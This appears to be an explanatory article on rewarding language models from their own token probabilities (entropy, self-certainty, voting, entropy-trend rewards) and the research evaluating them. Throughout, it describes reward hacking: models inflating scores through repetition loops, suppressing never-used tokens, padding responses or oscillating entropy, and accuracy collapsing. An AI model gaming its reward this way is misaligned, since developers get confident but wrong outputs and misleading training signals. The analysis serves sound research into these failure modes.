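# Rewards computed from a language model's own token probabilities, and how degenerate outputs exploit them

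## What it means to reward a model for the shape of its own probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, a program gives each answer a number called the reward, and an update makes the high-reward answers more likely. The reward usually comes from outside the model, such as from a person's preference, a reference answer, or a test that the answer passes or fails. In 2025, several research groups began computing it from only the probabilities the model assigned while writing, or the agreement among its own samples. Most of these rewards rise when the probabilities concentrate on few options. Others depend on how uncertainty changes along the answer, for instance whether it falls steadily or fluctuates.

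Such a number is an *intrinsic reward*, computed without checking whether the answer is right. Training on it often makes models more accurate for a while, then less accurate. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found this pattern across the intrinsic methods they tested in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Explaining both the rise and the fall requires a little probability and reinforcement learning.

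### Tokens, probabilities and entropy

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities sum to 1 and make up the *next-token distribution*. To produce text, software draws one token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

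π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.36. This product shrinks quickly as responses get longer. Two hundred tokens at 0.9 each give less than one in a billion, although the model was fairly sure at every step. Researchers therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities, and often divide the sum by the number of tokens. Without this division, a short response tends to get a higher reward than a long one just because it is short.

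*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average surprise, where the surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability:

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens and entropy is measured in bits, using base-2 logarithms. If each token has probability 0.25, each carries a surprise of 2 bits, and the entropy is also 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the likely token contributes about 0.04 bits and the other three about 0.20 combined, so the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is zero.

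The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(v) log (P(v) / Q(v))

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. It is 1.76 bits from the peaked distribution above to the flat one, but 2.99 bits from the flat one to the peaked one, because that direction weights all four tokens equally and so counts the three near-zero probabilities heavily. Two rewards that both seem to measure confidence can differ in which direction they use.

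The surprise of a sampled response depends only on the probabilities of the sampled tokens, whereas entropy depends on the whole next-token distribution at each step. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of this field, and warn that neither is a probability of being correct. For example, a model can assign a probability of 0.97 to a wrong digit.

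### How a reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. It is a distribution over responses to a prompt, and a response sampled from it during training is called a *rollout*. Training aims to raise the average reward of rollouts, but a checker's verdict of "right" or "wrong" has no gradient that an optimiser could propagate back to the model's weights.

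The *policy gradient* gets round this. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the derivation, which turns on one identity: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this into the average reward J yields an expression that is again an average over the policy's own rollouts:

∇J = E[ A(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

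Training samples some responses, then adjusts the weights to make each response more probable if its *advantage*, A, is positive and less probable if A is negative. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the size of A. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, which is roughly the policy's average reward on that prompt. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The update can reinforce only responses that the policy samples.

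Much of the work on reasoning uses a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of the DeepSeekMath project in 2024. For each prompt it samples a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, and sets

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a line of padding in a high-reward answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. It also clips the ratio between each token's new and old probability, so moving the probability past a set limit on one batch of rollouts does not improve the objective further.

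Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a trivial difference in an intrinsic reward into a large difference in advantage. Rewards of 0 or 1 often tie. If all rollouts in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025), a paper on reusing old rollouts, describes this as a common drawback of GRPO on very easy or very hard tasks, and with policies whose outputs have lost variety. A reward on a continuous scale, such as average entropy, rarely ties. Three rollouts scoring 0.801, 0.802 and 0.803 get the same advantages as three scoring 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, namely −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

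The *KL penalty* counters such pushes. Training subtracts β × KL(π || π_ref) from the objective, where π_ref is a reference model, normally the one from which training started, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from it. In practice, this restraint can be weaker than it sounds. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes one of the best-known reasoning models, reports a β of 0.001. The developers also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited only how far the policy moved after each replacement. According to Lambert, many later reasoning projects drop the penalty altogether.

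### A checked answer and a self-scored one

*DeepSeek-R1* is also the standard example of a *verifiable reward*. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, and a rule compared it with the known solution. For programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. The R1-Zero model was trained with these checks and an equally weighted reward for keeping to the prescribed format, without any worked solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

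An intrinsic reward is used instead of comparing the model's answer with the known solution, and the rest of the training procedure stays the same. He et al. sort the proposed intrinsic rewards into certainty-based rewards, which measure confidence from the model's probabilities, and ensemble-based rewards, which measure agreement across rollouts. The simplest ensemble-based reward is the *majority-vote reward*, which gives 1 to each rollout whose final answer matches the most common answer in the group and 0 to the others.

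Suppose that a model, asked for 17 × 24, produces eight rollouts. Three end in 408, which is right, and five in 398.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Verifiable reward | Advantage | Majority-vote reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 3 | 1 | +1.29 | 0 | −1.29 |
| 398 | 5 | 0 | −0.77 | 1 | +0.77 |

The eight texts and the optimiser are the same under both rewards, but every sign is reversed. If the split had been five to three in favour of 408, the two rewards would have agreed exactly. An intrinsic reward trains the model towards the correct answer when the model is already more likely to produce it.

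A reward based on the model's own confidence can change during training even when the text being scored does not. The correct answer to 17 × 24 stays the same throughout training, but a model's confidence in a given text depends on its current weights, which change with each update. The policy can therefore earn more reward either by changing what it writes or by becoming more confident in what it already writes.

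### Proxies, and what optimisation does to them

Confidence is used here as a substitute for correctness, which makes it a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that we optimise instead of what we want. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a proxy with the ground truth reward, the score that would capture the intended behaviour exactly. It uses the usual name *reward hacking* for the case where maximising the proxy leaves the ground truth reward poor.

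Suppose a model's confident answers are right 80% of the time and its hesitant ones 50%. Selecting the confident answers from a set of ordinary samples is then sensible. Training the model to be confident, however, changes the answers it produces. Each update moves probability toward whatever scored well, and the next batch is sampled from the updated model. After hundreds of updates, the outputs may look nothing like the samples on which the 80% was measured, so there is no guarantee that confidence still predicts correctness. For example, text that repeats one phrase over and over is highly predictable but doesn't answer the question.

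Other kinds of reward have these problems too. Shang and colleagues point out that verifiable rewards are also proxies, because rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes parse the final answer incorrectly, and unit tests for code never cover every case. The DeepSeek developers chose not to use learned reward models (networks trained to predict a quality score) on reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking of such models in large-scale training.

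Not every error in a proxy reward does damage. In a simplified mathematical setting, with a single prompt and exact gradients, Shang and colleagues prove that wrongly scored outputs hardly affect training over a bounded period if the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to produce them. Some errors help, since scoring a mediocre answer too low can keep the policy from settling on it. An error's effect depends on whether the policy can reach the wrongly scored output and whether that output's reward is higher than the policy's current average. But their analysis holds the proxy fixed while the policy changes. An intrinsic reward changes too, so the finding that some errors are harmless or helpful does not automatically apply to it.

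### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers trained models using the models' own confidence long before reasoning language models existed. *Semi-Supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) trained classifiers on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It kept the ordinary loss on the labelled examples and added a term that penalised high entropy in the predictions for the rest. A classifier is unsure near the boundary between two classes, so the extra term pushes the boundary out of regions crowded with examples. This works if the classes form separate clusters. Grandvalet and Bengio weighted the unlabelled data, which gave some protection when the classes overlapped.

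Later work on semi-supervised learning found that the entropy term can fail in ways that resemble failures seen today. *Semi-Supervised Learning via Compact Latent Space Clustering* (2018) warns that before the clusters have formed, the term can cause confirmation bias, making the classifier more confident in its early mistakes. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) notes that a network with enough capacity can reach low entropy by bending its decision boundary around individual data points, satisfying the objective without learning anything about the classes.

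Labelled examples still influenced training in those methods. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) dropped them in *Tent*, which takes a trained image classifier, shows it unlabelled test images that differ from its training data (blurred or noisy ones, for example) and adjusts it to lower the entropy of its predictions. They justified this by observing that, on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates. On ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted photographs, Tent reduced the error to 44.0%, against 49.9% for a baseline that only re-estimated the network's normalisation statistics.

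"Tent: Fully Test-Time Adaptation by Entropy Minimization" adapts a classifier to new data by minimising the entropy of its predictions. For a single image, this objective has a trivial solution, which is to put all probability on the class the model already favours. To guard against this, the method optimises whole batches of images together through shared parameters, and it adjusts only scale and shift parameters that make up less than 1% of the model. It still failed on one hard transfer, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers. The unadapted classifier was wrong on 71.3% of the images, so making it more confident was unlikely to help, and minimising entropy raised the error rate to 79.8%.

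He and colleagues trace certainty-based rewards for language models back through this line of work. The move to language models, most of it in 2025, matters because a language model writes the text on which its next predictions depend, whereas an image classifier cannot alter the photograph it is given. Training can therefore raise a language model's confidence by steering it toward text that is easy to predict.

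### Why a reward without labels attracts interest

Intrinsic rewards are attractive partly because they need only prompts, which are plentiful. A verifiable reward needs a reference answer or a test suite for each new problem, and in expert fields these are expensive to produce. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, note that such checkers are of little use where no accessible answer exists. The hope is that models can improve without labelled answers, which He and colleagues compare to pretraining, where models improved by training on vast amounts of unlabelled text.

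Reliable answers also become hard to get at any price as models approach or pass human experts in a specialised field. Yang and colleagues add that long chains of reasoning take people longer to judge, and that on tasks near the limit of expert ability, judges may need a model's help to find the errors.

This second motive is hard to reconcile with the method. According to Yang and colleagues, a certainty reward is useful only to the extent that confidence tracks correctness, and measuring that requires correct answers. Hardly anyone can check whether a label-free reward favors correct answers on the problems where it would be most valuable. Most experiments therefore use mathematics and code, where researchers know the answers but keep them out of the reward.

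## Confidence measures and what each one prefers

A response of 300 tokens comes with 300 next-token distributions, each covering the model's whole vocabulary. A confidence reward reduces these distributions to a single number, and research groups do this in quite different ways. In the formulas below, y is a response of T tokens to a prompt x, p_t is the distribution from which the sampler drew token y_t, and V is the vocabulary size. Logarithms are natural, so entropy is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

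### Entropy and the probability of the sampled text

The simplest measure takes the entropy of each next-token distribution, averages it over the response and reverses the sign:

R(y) = −(1/T) Σ_t H(p_t)

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses negative entropy as the only reward in a method called RENT. The entropy is computed from the next-token distributions of the model being trained and averaged over every token of the response, including the reasoning and the final answer. The reward is higher when the model has few plausible continuations at each step, and it reaches its maximum of zero when every next token is certain.

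Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, proposed nearly the same reward under the name EM-RL, also scored by the model being trained. They summed the entropies instead of averaging them, so every additional uncertain token lowers the reward. He and colleagues later listed the EM-RL rewards in averaged form, as did Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *No Free Lunch*, though the latter mention that they added the division by length to one of them. Two papers can therefore both report results for "entropy minimisation" after training on different rewards.

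EM-RL has a second version, which uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the sampler actually drew:

R(y) = log π(y | x) = Σ_t log p_t(y_t)

Dividing by T gives the average log-probability. Agarwal and colleagues call this the trajectory-level entropy estimate, although for a single response it is just a log-probability. Its average over many sampled responses, with the sign reversed, estimates the entropy of the policy's distribution over whole responses. The summed token entropies have the same average, so the two EM-RL rewards agree in expectation.

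Log-probability and entropy rewards score individual responses differently, which matters because training compares individual responses. Suppose the next-token distribution is 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Its entropy is 0.17 nats whichever token is sampled, but the log-probability is −0.03 for the likely token and −4.61 for any of the others. So a log-probability reward penalises a response for containing unlikely tokens, while an entropy reward penalises it for containing positions where the model's next-token distribution was spread out. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the log-probability version for shorter problems with a few acceptable solutions, and the entropy version for long chains of reasoning, where they want the model to be confident at every step.

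### From the probability of a response to agreement among answers

Confidence can also be measured by counting how many responses give the same final answer. For its majority-vote reward, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes the vote over the final answers of 64 responses to each problem, then trains on 32 of those responses. *SelectTTRL* (2026), a later method for choosing which problems to train on, keeps the same voting rule. The winning answer only needs more votes than any other answer, not more than half, so ten votes out of 64 can be enough.

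The majority-vote reward uses no token probabilities, but it does measure how concentrated the model's answers are. Its average over the voting pool is the share of samples that give the leading answer, which *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the match rate. The model being trained supplies the votes, so the leading answer, which serves as the problem's label, can change from one update to the next.

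Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, started from voting and looked for a formula that would do the same job without extracting any answers. They considered the chance that two independently sampled responses are identical:

Σ_y π(y | x)² = E[ π(y | x) ]

The right-hand side is the average probability that the model assigns to its own samples. It is largest when one response has all the probability. Li and colleagues' method, RLSC, therefore weights each response by its whole-response probability, π(y | x). They describe the scorer as a frozen copy of the model, but in their pseudo-code the weight comes from the current model with gradients blocked, so the scorer is frozen only during each update.

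A vote compares final answers, but Li and colleagues' formula compares entire texts, so it treats two correct solutions with different wording as disagreeing. Whole-response probabilities are also tiny, often below one in a billion. Li and colleagues report that training works better if they add a small constant, such as 0.1, to the weight. That constant then makes up almost the entire weight, so long responses get almost equal weights however confident the model was. This makes it hard to tell how much of the method's effect comes from confidence.

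Voting ignores the size of the majority, so a split of 33 to 31 produces the same label as a split of 63 to 1. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the method for discarding everything about the answer distribution except its most common value. Voting also needs answers that a program can extract and compare. Agarwal and colleagues used a softer version as a baseline, rewarding each response by the fraction of samples that share its answer, but they could not apply it to their coding tasks.

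A model's token confidence can be high when its sampled answers disagree, and low when they agree. For example, a model might have an even chance of choosing either of two methods early in a 200-token solution, and write everything else with certainty. Its average entropy is 0.69 / 200, or about 0.003 nats per token, which is close to a perfect score of zero. But if the two methods lead to different answers, the samples split evenly between them. Conversely, if 64 differently worded solutions all end in the same number, the match rate is 100%, though the token entropy may be high.

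### Confidence in the answer alone

One way to keep a decisive choice from disappearing in a long average is to score only the final answer. van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, do this in a method called RLSF. Their measure is the gap between the two likeliest tokens, averaged over the M tokens of the answer:

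R(y) = (1/M) Σ_(answer tokens) [ largest probability in p_t − second largest probability in p_t ]

The scorer is a frozen model. For each question, van Niekerk and colleagues take the ten most likely first tokens and extend each into a candidate solution by repeatedly choosing the most likely next token. They add the words "So the answer is" to make the model restate its answer, find that answer in the original solution, and compute the gap there. They then rank the ten solutions by their gaps and use the ranking either to train a separate reward model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, or directly as preference data for the policy.

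A large gap means that no other token was nearly as probable as the chosen one. Probabilities below the second-highest don't affect the measure, and neither does any uncertainty in the reasoning. Averaging the gaps can also hide uncertainty about a single token. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and gives 398 and 408 similar probabilities. The gap on the first digit might be 0.1. Once that digit is fixed, the other two are nearly certain, with gaps near 1, so the average is about 0.7.

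On three mathematics datasets, Prabhudesai and colleagues computed entropy over different parts of the response and checked how well each version correlated with accuracy. The last portion of the response did clearly better than the first. The final-answer tokens alone did poorly, and the researchers conclude that confidence in those tokens is not well calibrated, although their introduction singles them out as especially informative. One plausible explanation is that the model is often copying a number it already reached in its reasoning, which it can do confidently whether or not the number is right. The result counts against scoring the answer alone, although the test used entropy and not the gap between the top two tokens.

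### Self-certainty and the tokens that nobody would choose

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, introduced self-certainty as a way to pick the best of N sampled responses. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, then made it the sole reward in a training method called Intuitor. Self-certainty is the average divergence of the next-token distribution from the uniform distribution U:

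R(y) = (1/T) Σ_t KL(U || p_t) = −(1/(T·V)) Σ_t Σ_v log( V · p_t(v) )

The outer average covers all tokens of the response. The model being trained computes the score. When Zhao and colleagues tried a frozen copy of the starting model instead, accuracy collapsed near the 100th update.

Negative entropy also measures how far the token distribution is from uniform. It equals KL(p_t || U) minus the constant log V, which doesn't affect how responses in a group compare. Self-certainty uses the same divergence in the opposite direction, so unlike negative entropy, it gives a nearly impossible token as much weight as a likely one.

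This is enough to reverse a ranking. Take two distributions over a vocabulary of four tokens:

A = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01)

B = (0.5, 0.499998, 0.000001, 0.000001)

Most people would call A more confident than B, because A has one token that is clearly the most likely, while B splits almost all of its probability about equally between two of the four tokens.

| Measure | A | B | More confident |
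|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy in nats (lower is more confident) | 0.17 | 0.69 | A |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 0.96 | 0.000002 | A |
| Chance that two draws agree | 0.94 | 0.50 | A |
| Self-certainty | 2.08 | 5.87 | B |

Self-certainty averages minus the logarithm of each probability and then subtracts log 4, which is 1.386. For A, the average is (0.03 + 4.61 + 4.61 + 4.61) / 4, or 3.461, leaving 2.075. For B, it is (0.69 + 0.69 + 13.82 + 13.82) / 4, or 7.254, leaving 5.868. The reversal occurs because nearly all of B's score comes from the two tokens that the sampler will almost never draw. Lowering their probabilities from one in a million to one in a trillion raises self-certainty to 12.78, even though the entropy is still 0.69 and the sampler still chooses almost evenly between the other two tokens.

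Self-certainty therefore has no maximum, whereas negative entropy cannot exceed zero. The same effect occurs in large vocabularies. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, almost all are implausible at any given step, so halving the probability of every implausible token adds about 0.69 to self-certainty, and each further halving adds the same amount.

A truncated measure related to self-certainty has the same property. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) defines token confidence as minus the average log-probability of the k most likely tokens. A scores higher with k = 2 (2.32 against 0.69), but B scores higher with k = 3 (5.07 against 3.08) because its average then includes one of the unused tokens.

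How much this matters in ordinary training is less clear. Zhang and colleagues prove that rewarding any of self-certainty, negative token entropy or average log-probability reduces the policy's entropy, and they call the three partially equivalent. Their proofs for self-certainty and log-probability assume that the policy is a table of separately adjustable probabilities, which a neural network is not. He and colleagues describe minimising entropy and maximising self-certainty as functionally similar. These results don't contradict the example, because the proofs concern the direction in which training moves a given policy, while the example compares two distributions. Group-based training does make such comparisons, since it ranks responses to the same prompt, and two responses can differ mostly in how little probability the model gives to tokens that were never likely to be chosen.

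### The case for self-certainty

Zhao and colleagues knew that self-certainty and entropy use the divergence in opposite directions, and they chose self-certainty partly for empirical reasons. Citing Kang and colleagues, they argue that self-certainty is less biased toward long responses and is the only one of the confidence measures that becomes more useful as the number of candidates grows.

Kang and colleagues compared the measures on LiveBench-Math questions, using 64 responses per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Confidence rose with response length for every measure except self-certainty, which stayed roughly flat. They then used each measure to pick one response out of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Only self-certainty kept picking more accurate responses as the number of options grew to 64. Accuracy with the other measures levelled off or declined after 16.

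This second result is worth checking before using a measure as a reward, because picking the top scorer from a larger pool is a mild form of optimisation. If bad responses get a measure's highest scores, a larger pool will contain more of them and accuracy will fall. Self-certainty was the only measure that passed this test.

But this test is lenient. Kang and colleagues removed responses from which they could not extract an answer, including some of those most likely to have misleading scores, and the rest came from an ordinary model that had not been trained to score well. Even so, there were signs that extreme scores were unreliable. On the MATH dataset, with 64 samples, picking the most self-certain response gave 56.7% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for a plain vote. Choosing the answer whose supporting responses had the highest average self-certainty did worse, and its accuracy fell from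 46.9% with 8 samples to 32.9% with 64. Under that rule, a single unusually confident response can outrank an answer that appears forty times.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the measures in training. Rewards based on entropy or log-probability broke down through repetition or runaway changes in length, while self-certainty held up better. The A and B example doesn't refute this result, but it means that any preference for self-certainty has to be based on its observed behaviour, since a high score doesn't guarantee that the model strongly favours one option.

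### Weighting a response and differentiating its score

There are two ways to train on any of these measures, and the choice between them can matter as much as the formula. Let s(y) be the confidence score of a response. Its average over the policy's samples is J = Σ_y π(y | x) s(y). Both π and s depend on the model's weights, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇J = E[ s(y) ∇ log π(y | x) ] + E[ ∇ s(y) ]

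The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, with the score in place of the advantage. The second adjusts the model so that the text it has written scores higher. Standard reinforcement learning treats the score as a fixed number for each response and uses only the first term. Intuitor, RENT and EM-RL work this way. Agarwal and colleagues also tested EM-FT, which samples a response and directly minimises the entropy of its next-token distributions. EM-FT uses only the second term and never compares one response with another.

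Weighting and direct differentiation can have very different effects, as a prompt with a one-token answer shows. Every rollout starts from the same distribution, so every rollout has the same entropy and self-certainty. All the advantages are therefore zero and the model learns nothing from weighting, whereas direct differentiation immediately sharpens the distribution. In longer responses, weighting works by favouring early tokens that lead to text where the model is more confident.

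For some measures the distinction hardly matters. If the score is log π(y | x), the second term averages to zero because probabilities sum to 1. If the score is π(y | x), as in RLSC, the two terms are equal, so dropping one only halves the size of the step.

Whether self-certainty is used as the loss or as a weight matters a great deal. In an ablation, Zhao and colleagues used negative self-certainty directly as the loss. Self-certainty rose sharply, while accuracy improved at first and then collapsed. When they used self-certainty only to weight responses, training remained stable and accuracy ended higher. Their explanation is that weighting uses self-certainty only to rank responses against each other, which gives the model less opportunity to inflate the score.

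The gradients suggest a more specific explanation. A model computes each token's probability p from a raw score called a *logit*, and the derivative of self-certainty with respect to that logit is p − 1/V. For each of the one-in-a-million tokens in B, this gives a downward push of about 0.25, which does not fade as the token becomes rarer. For negative entropy, the push is about 0.000013 and shrinks toward zero along with the probability. A model trained directly on self-certainty can therefore keep increasing its reward indefinitely by suppressing unused tokens.

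That would also fit the results for EM-FT, the direct entropy method, which improved average accuracy on mathematics and code in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments. But the two groups used different models, data and training lengths, so we can't tell whether the choice of measure caused the difference in results. None of these papers compared direct self-certainty with direct entropy in the same experiment.

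Weighting does not guarantee stability either. When Zhao and colleagues first applied their original Intuitor recipe to larger models, the models' behaviour collapsed at the start of training. They fixed this by simplifying the system prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more responses per problem. Zhang and colleagues, who also weighted responses with GRPO, saw accuracy start to decline after about 20 updates in most of their runs, whether the reward was self-certainty, token entropy or average log-probability.

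## Measures of order and counts of jumps along a response

A confidence reward averages uncertainty over a response, so it doesn't depend on where the uncertainty occurred. A response that starts unsure and ends certain can have the same average entropy as one that starts certain and ends unsure. Sequence-shape rewards are meant to distinguish the two by measuring how entropy changes over the response.

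Most published versions are meant to shorten reasoning. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens more than a problem needs, and researchers hope that changes in entropy along a response can show which tokens were useful. They usually give the shape bonus only to correct answers, so it ranks correct responses against each other, while the reference answer still determines which responses are correct.

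### Two simple measures

Simple versions of "order" and "discontinuity count" rewards help show what can go wrong, though these terms don't name established rewards. Let H_t be the entropy at step t of a response with T steps, where a step may be a token, a sentence or a paragraph.

Order = 1 − (1/T) Σ_t H_t / H_max

Jump count = number of steps where |H_t − H_(t−1)| is above a threshold

H_max is the entropy when all options are equally likely. Order is therefore 0 for a model that guesses at random throughout and 1 for a model that is always certain.

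Because H_max is a constant, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the reward is order or negative average entropy. Shuffling the entropies leaves order unchanged but can change the jump count.

The table compares four invented six-step responses. Each step has 20 options, so H_max is about 3.00 nats. The jump threshold is 0.5.

| | Steady descent | Alternation | Early drop | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
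| Entropies | 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Order | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Jump count | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| First minus last | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of drops | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

A reward for jumps favours text that alternates between predictable and unpredictable tokens. A model could produce this by listing random words in quotation marks, because the punctuation after each word is easy to predict. A penalty for jumps scores a loop as highly as a steady descent, and a loop is much easier to write. Both exploits follow from the definition, but none of the experiments described below trained on a raw jump count.

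### Rewarding a downward trend

The obvious way to reward falling uncertainty is to add up the changes in entropy. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, point out that this sum telescopes:

(H₁ − H₂) + (H₂ − H₃) + … + (H_(T−1) − H_T) = H₁ − H_T

Every entropy between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Steady descent, alternation and early drop therefore all score 2. A model could earn this reward with an unpredictable opening and a stock closing sentence, whatever came between them.

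The Entropy Trend Reward (ETR) avoids the cancellation by carrying part of each change forward:

S_t = γ S_(t−1) + (H_(t−1) − H_t), with S₁ = 0

R = S₂ + S₃ + … + S_T

Xiong and colleagues set γ to 0.9. A drop counts in full at the step where it happens, at 90% in the next step, at 81% in the one after, and so on, so early drops add more to the total than late ones. Rearranging the sum gives a form that is easier to interpret:

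R = Σ_t γ^(T−t) (H₁ − H_t)

The reward compares every later step with the first one. Alternation now scores 4.93, slightly below steady descent at 5.26. The early drop scores 8.19 because all of its later steps are certain.

A model could also exploit this form in two ways. First, it could raise the entropy of its opening step, which increases every term. Second, it could pad its response. Xiong and colleagues argue that extra steps are worthwhile only while they continue to reduce uncertainty, but a step that leaves entropy unchanged still adds γ × S_T, which is positive after a descent. Such padding could add up to nine times S_T in total. ETR splits a response into steps at blank lines, so a model could also change the number of steps through its formatting.

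Neither exploit appeared in the reported experiments, where responses became much shorter. Xiong and colleagues trained three models on 7,000 mathematics problems and tested them on three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average accuracy rose from 58.1% to 68.0%, while its average response fell from 8,500 tokens to 2,800. The other two, both Qwen3 models, gained 7.6 and 5.1 points, and their responses became 49% and 43% shorter.

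An ablation on the DeepSeek model confirmed the telescoping argument. Without the carry-forward, only the endpoints mattered, and GPQA responses still averaged 10,000 tokens, down from 11,300 before training. But accuracy averaged about 63% across the four benchmarks, so roughly half of the gain did not depend on the trend. It is uncertain whether the rest did, because the main comparisons include no run trained on correctness alone, and the largest difference between the two versions, ten points on the 2024 AIME, is three problems out of 30.

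In another ablation, more relevant to intrinsic rewards, Xiong and colleagues removed the correctness reward and trained on the entropy trend alone. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.0% on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, and from 43.3% to 23.3% on the AIME. GPQA accuracy rose from 24.2% to 29.8%, but guessing among its four options would get 25%. Responses on GPQA shrank to about 700 tokens as the model learned to lower its entropy quickly, with much less reasoning.

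### Rewarding only the drops

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, reward falls in entropy without penalising rises. They had found that entropy fell more sharply in correct responses to AIME problems than in incorrect ones. They also wanted to leave room for uncertainty, because uncertain tokens often mark points where a model chooses between approaches. Their Entropy Relief Reward (ERR) works on the T tokens of the reasoning that precedes the answer:

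r_t = max(H_(t−1) − H_t − 0.01, 0)

ERR = (Σ_t r_t) / log(T + 1)

Subtracting 0.01 removes very small fluctuations. The sum of the drops no longer telescopes, but it obeys a closely related identity:

sum of drops = (H₁ − H_T) + sum of rises

Entropy can't keep falling unless it also rises, so a model can earn more reward by becoming uncertain and then certain again. If we treat the six steps in the table as tokens, alternation has an ERR score of 3.07, compared with 1.00 for steady descent and 1.02 for the early drop. In a response of a thousand tokens, the difference between the starting and ending entropy is negligible, so rewarding drops is almost the same as rewarding rises.

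Longer responses also score higher. If drops occur at a constant rate, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens doubles the numerator but increases the denominator by only 10%, so the score rises by about 82%. Jiang and colleagues limit this effect with a cap on the reward and a second training phase that favours responses shorter than others in the same group.

They also checked for artificial oscillation after training a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on grade-school mathematics. Their first test was the ratio of total rises to total drops, which stayed near 1. They took this as a good sign, but the identity makes a ratio near 1 almost unavoidable, even if the model oscillates wildly. Total drops came to about 280 nats per response after the first phase, while the endpoints can differ by at most about 12 nats in a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

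The second test counted how often entropy changed direction. The count fell from about 1,013 per response under ordinary GRPO to 683 after the first phase and 610 after the second. But the responses also got shorter. Dividing by their average lengths gives about 0.44, 0.42 and 0.46 changes per token, so the rate hardly changed.

Drops of more than 0.5 nats nearly doubled in frequency, from 6.5 to 12.8 per 100 reasoning tokens. Jiang and colleagues interpret these drops as moments when the model settles part of the problem. Artificial oscillation would also make large drops more frequent, so we can't tell from the count alone which explanation is right.

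Other results favour their interpretation. Accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 84.6% to 88.1% in the first phase. The researchers also took correct responses, deleted long stretches that contained no large drop, and let the model continue from what was left. The model reached the right answer 72.4% of the time before training and 84.3% after the first phase, apparently because the text around the drops now contained more of the solution.

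Across five benchmarks, the two phases together reached 68.4% average accuracy, compared with 64.2% for GRPO with a correctness reward. Average length fell from 7,240 tokens to 5,450. The 68.4% comes from the best of four runs, chosen by validation accuracy; the four runs averaged 66.1%. Three larger models also improved on GRPO, by 2.3 to 3.1 points.

The entropy bonus's contribution is harder to determine. A correct answer receives 1 plus 0.3 times its ERR score, up to a total of 1.5, which it reaches at a score of about 1.67. Based on the reported frequency of large drops, a typical response would score roughly 10 or more. If the formula is applied as written, nearly all correct responses would therefore receive the same reward, and the bonus could not rank them.

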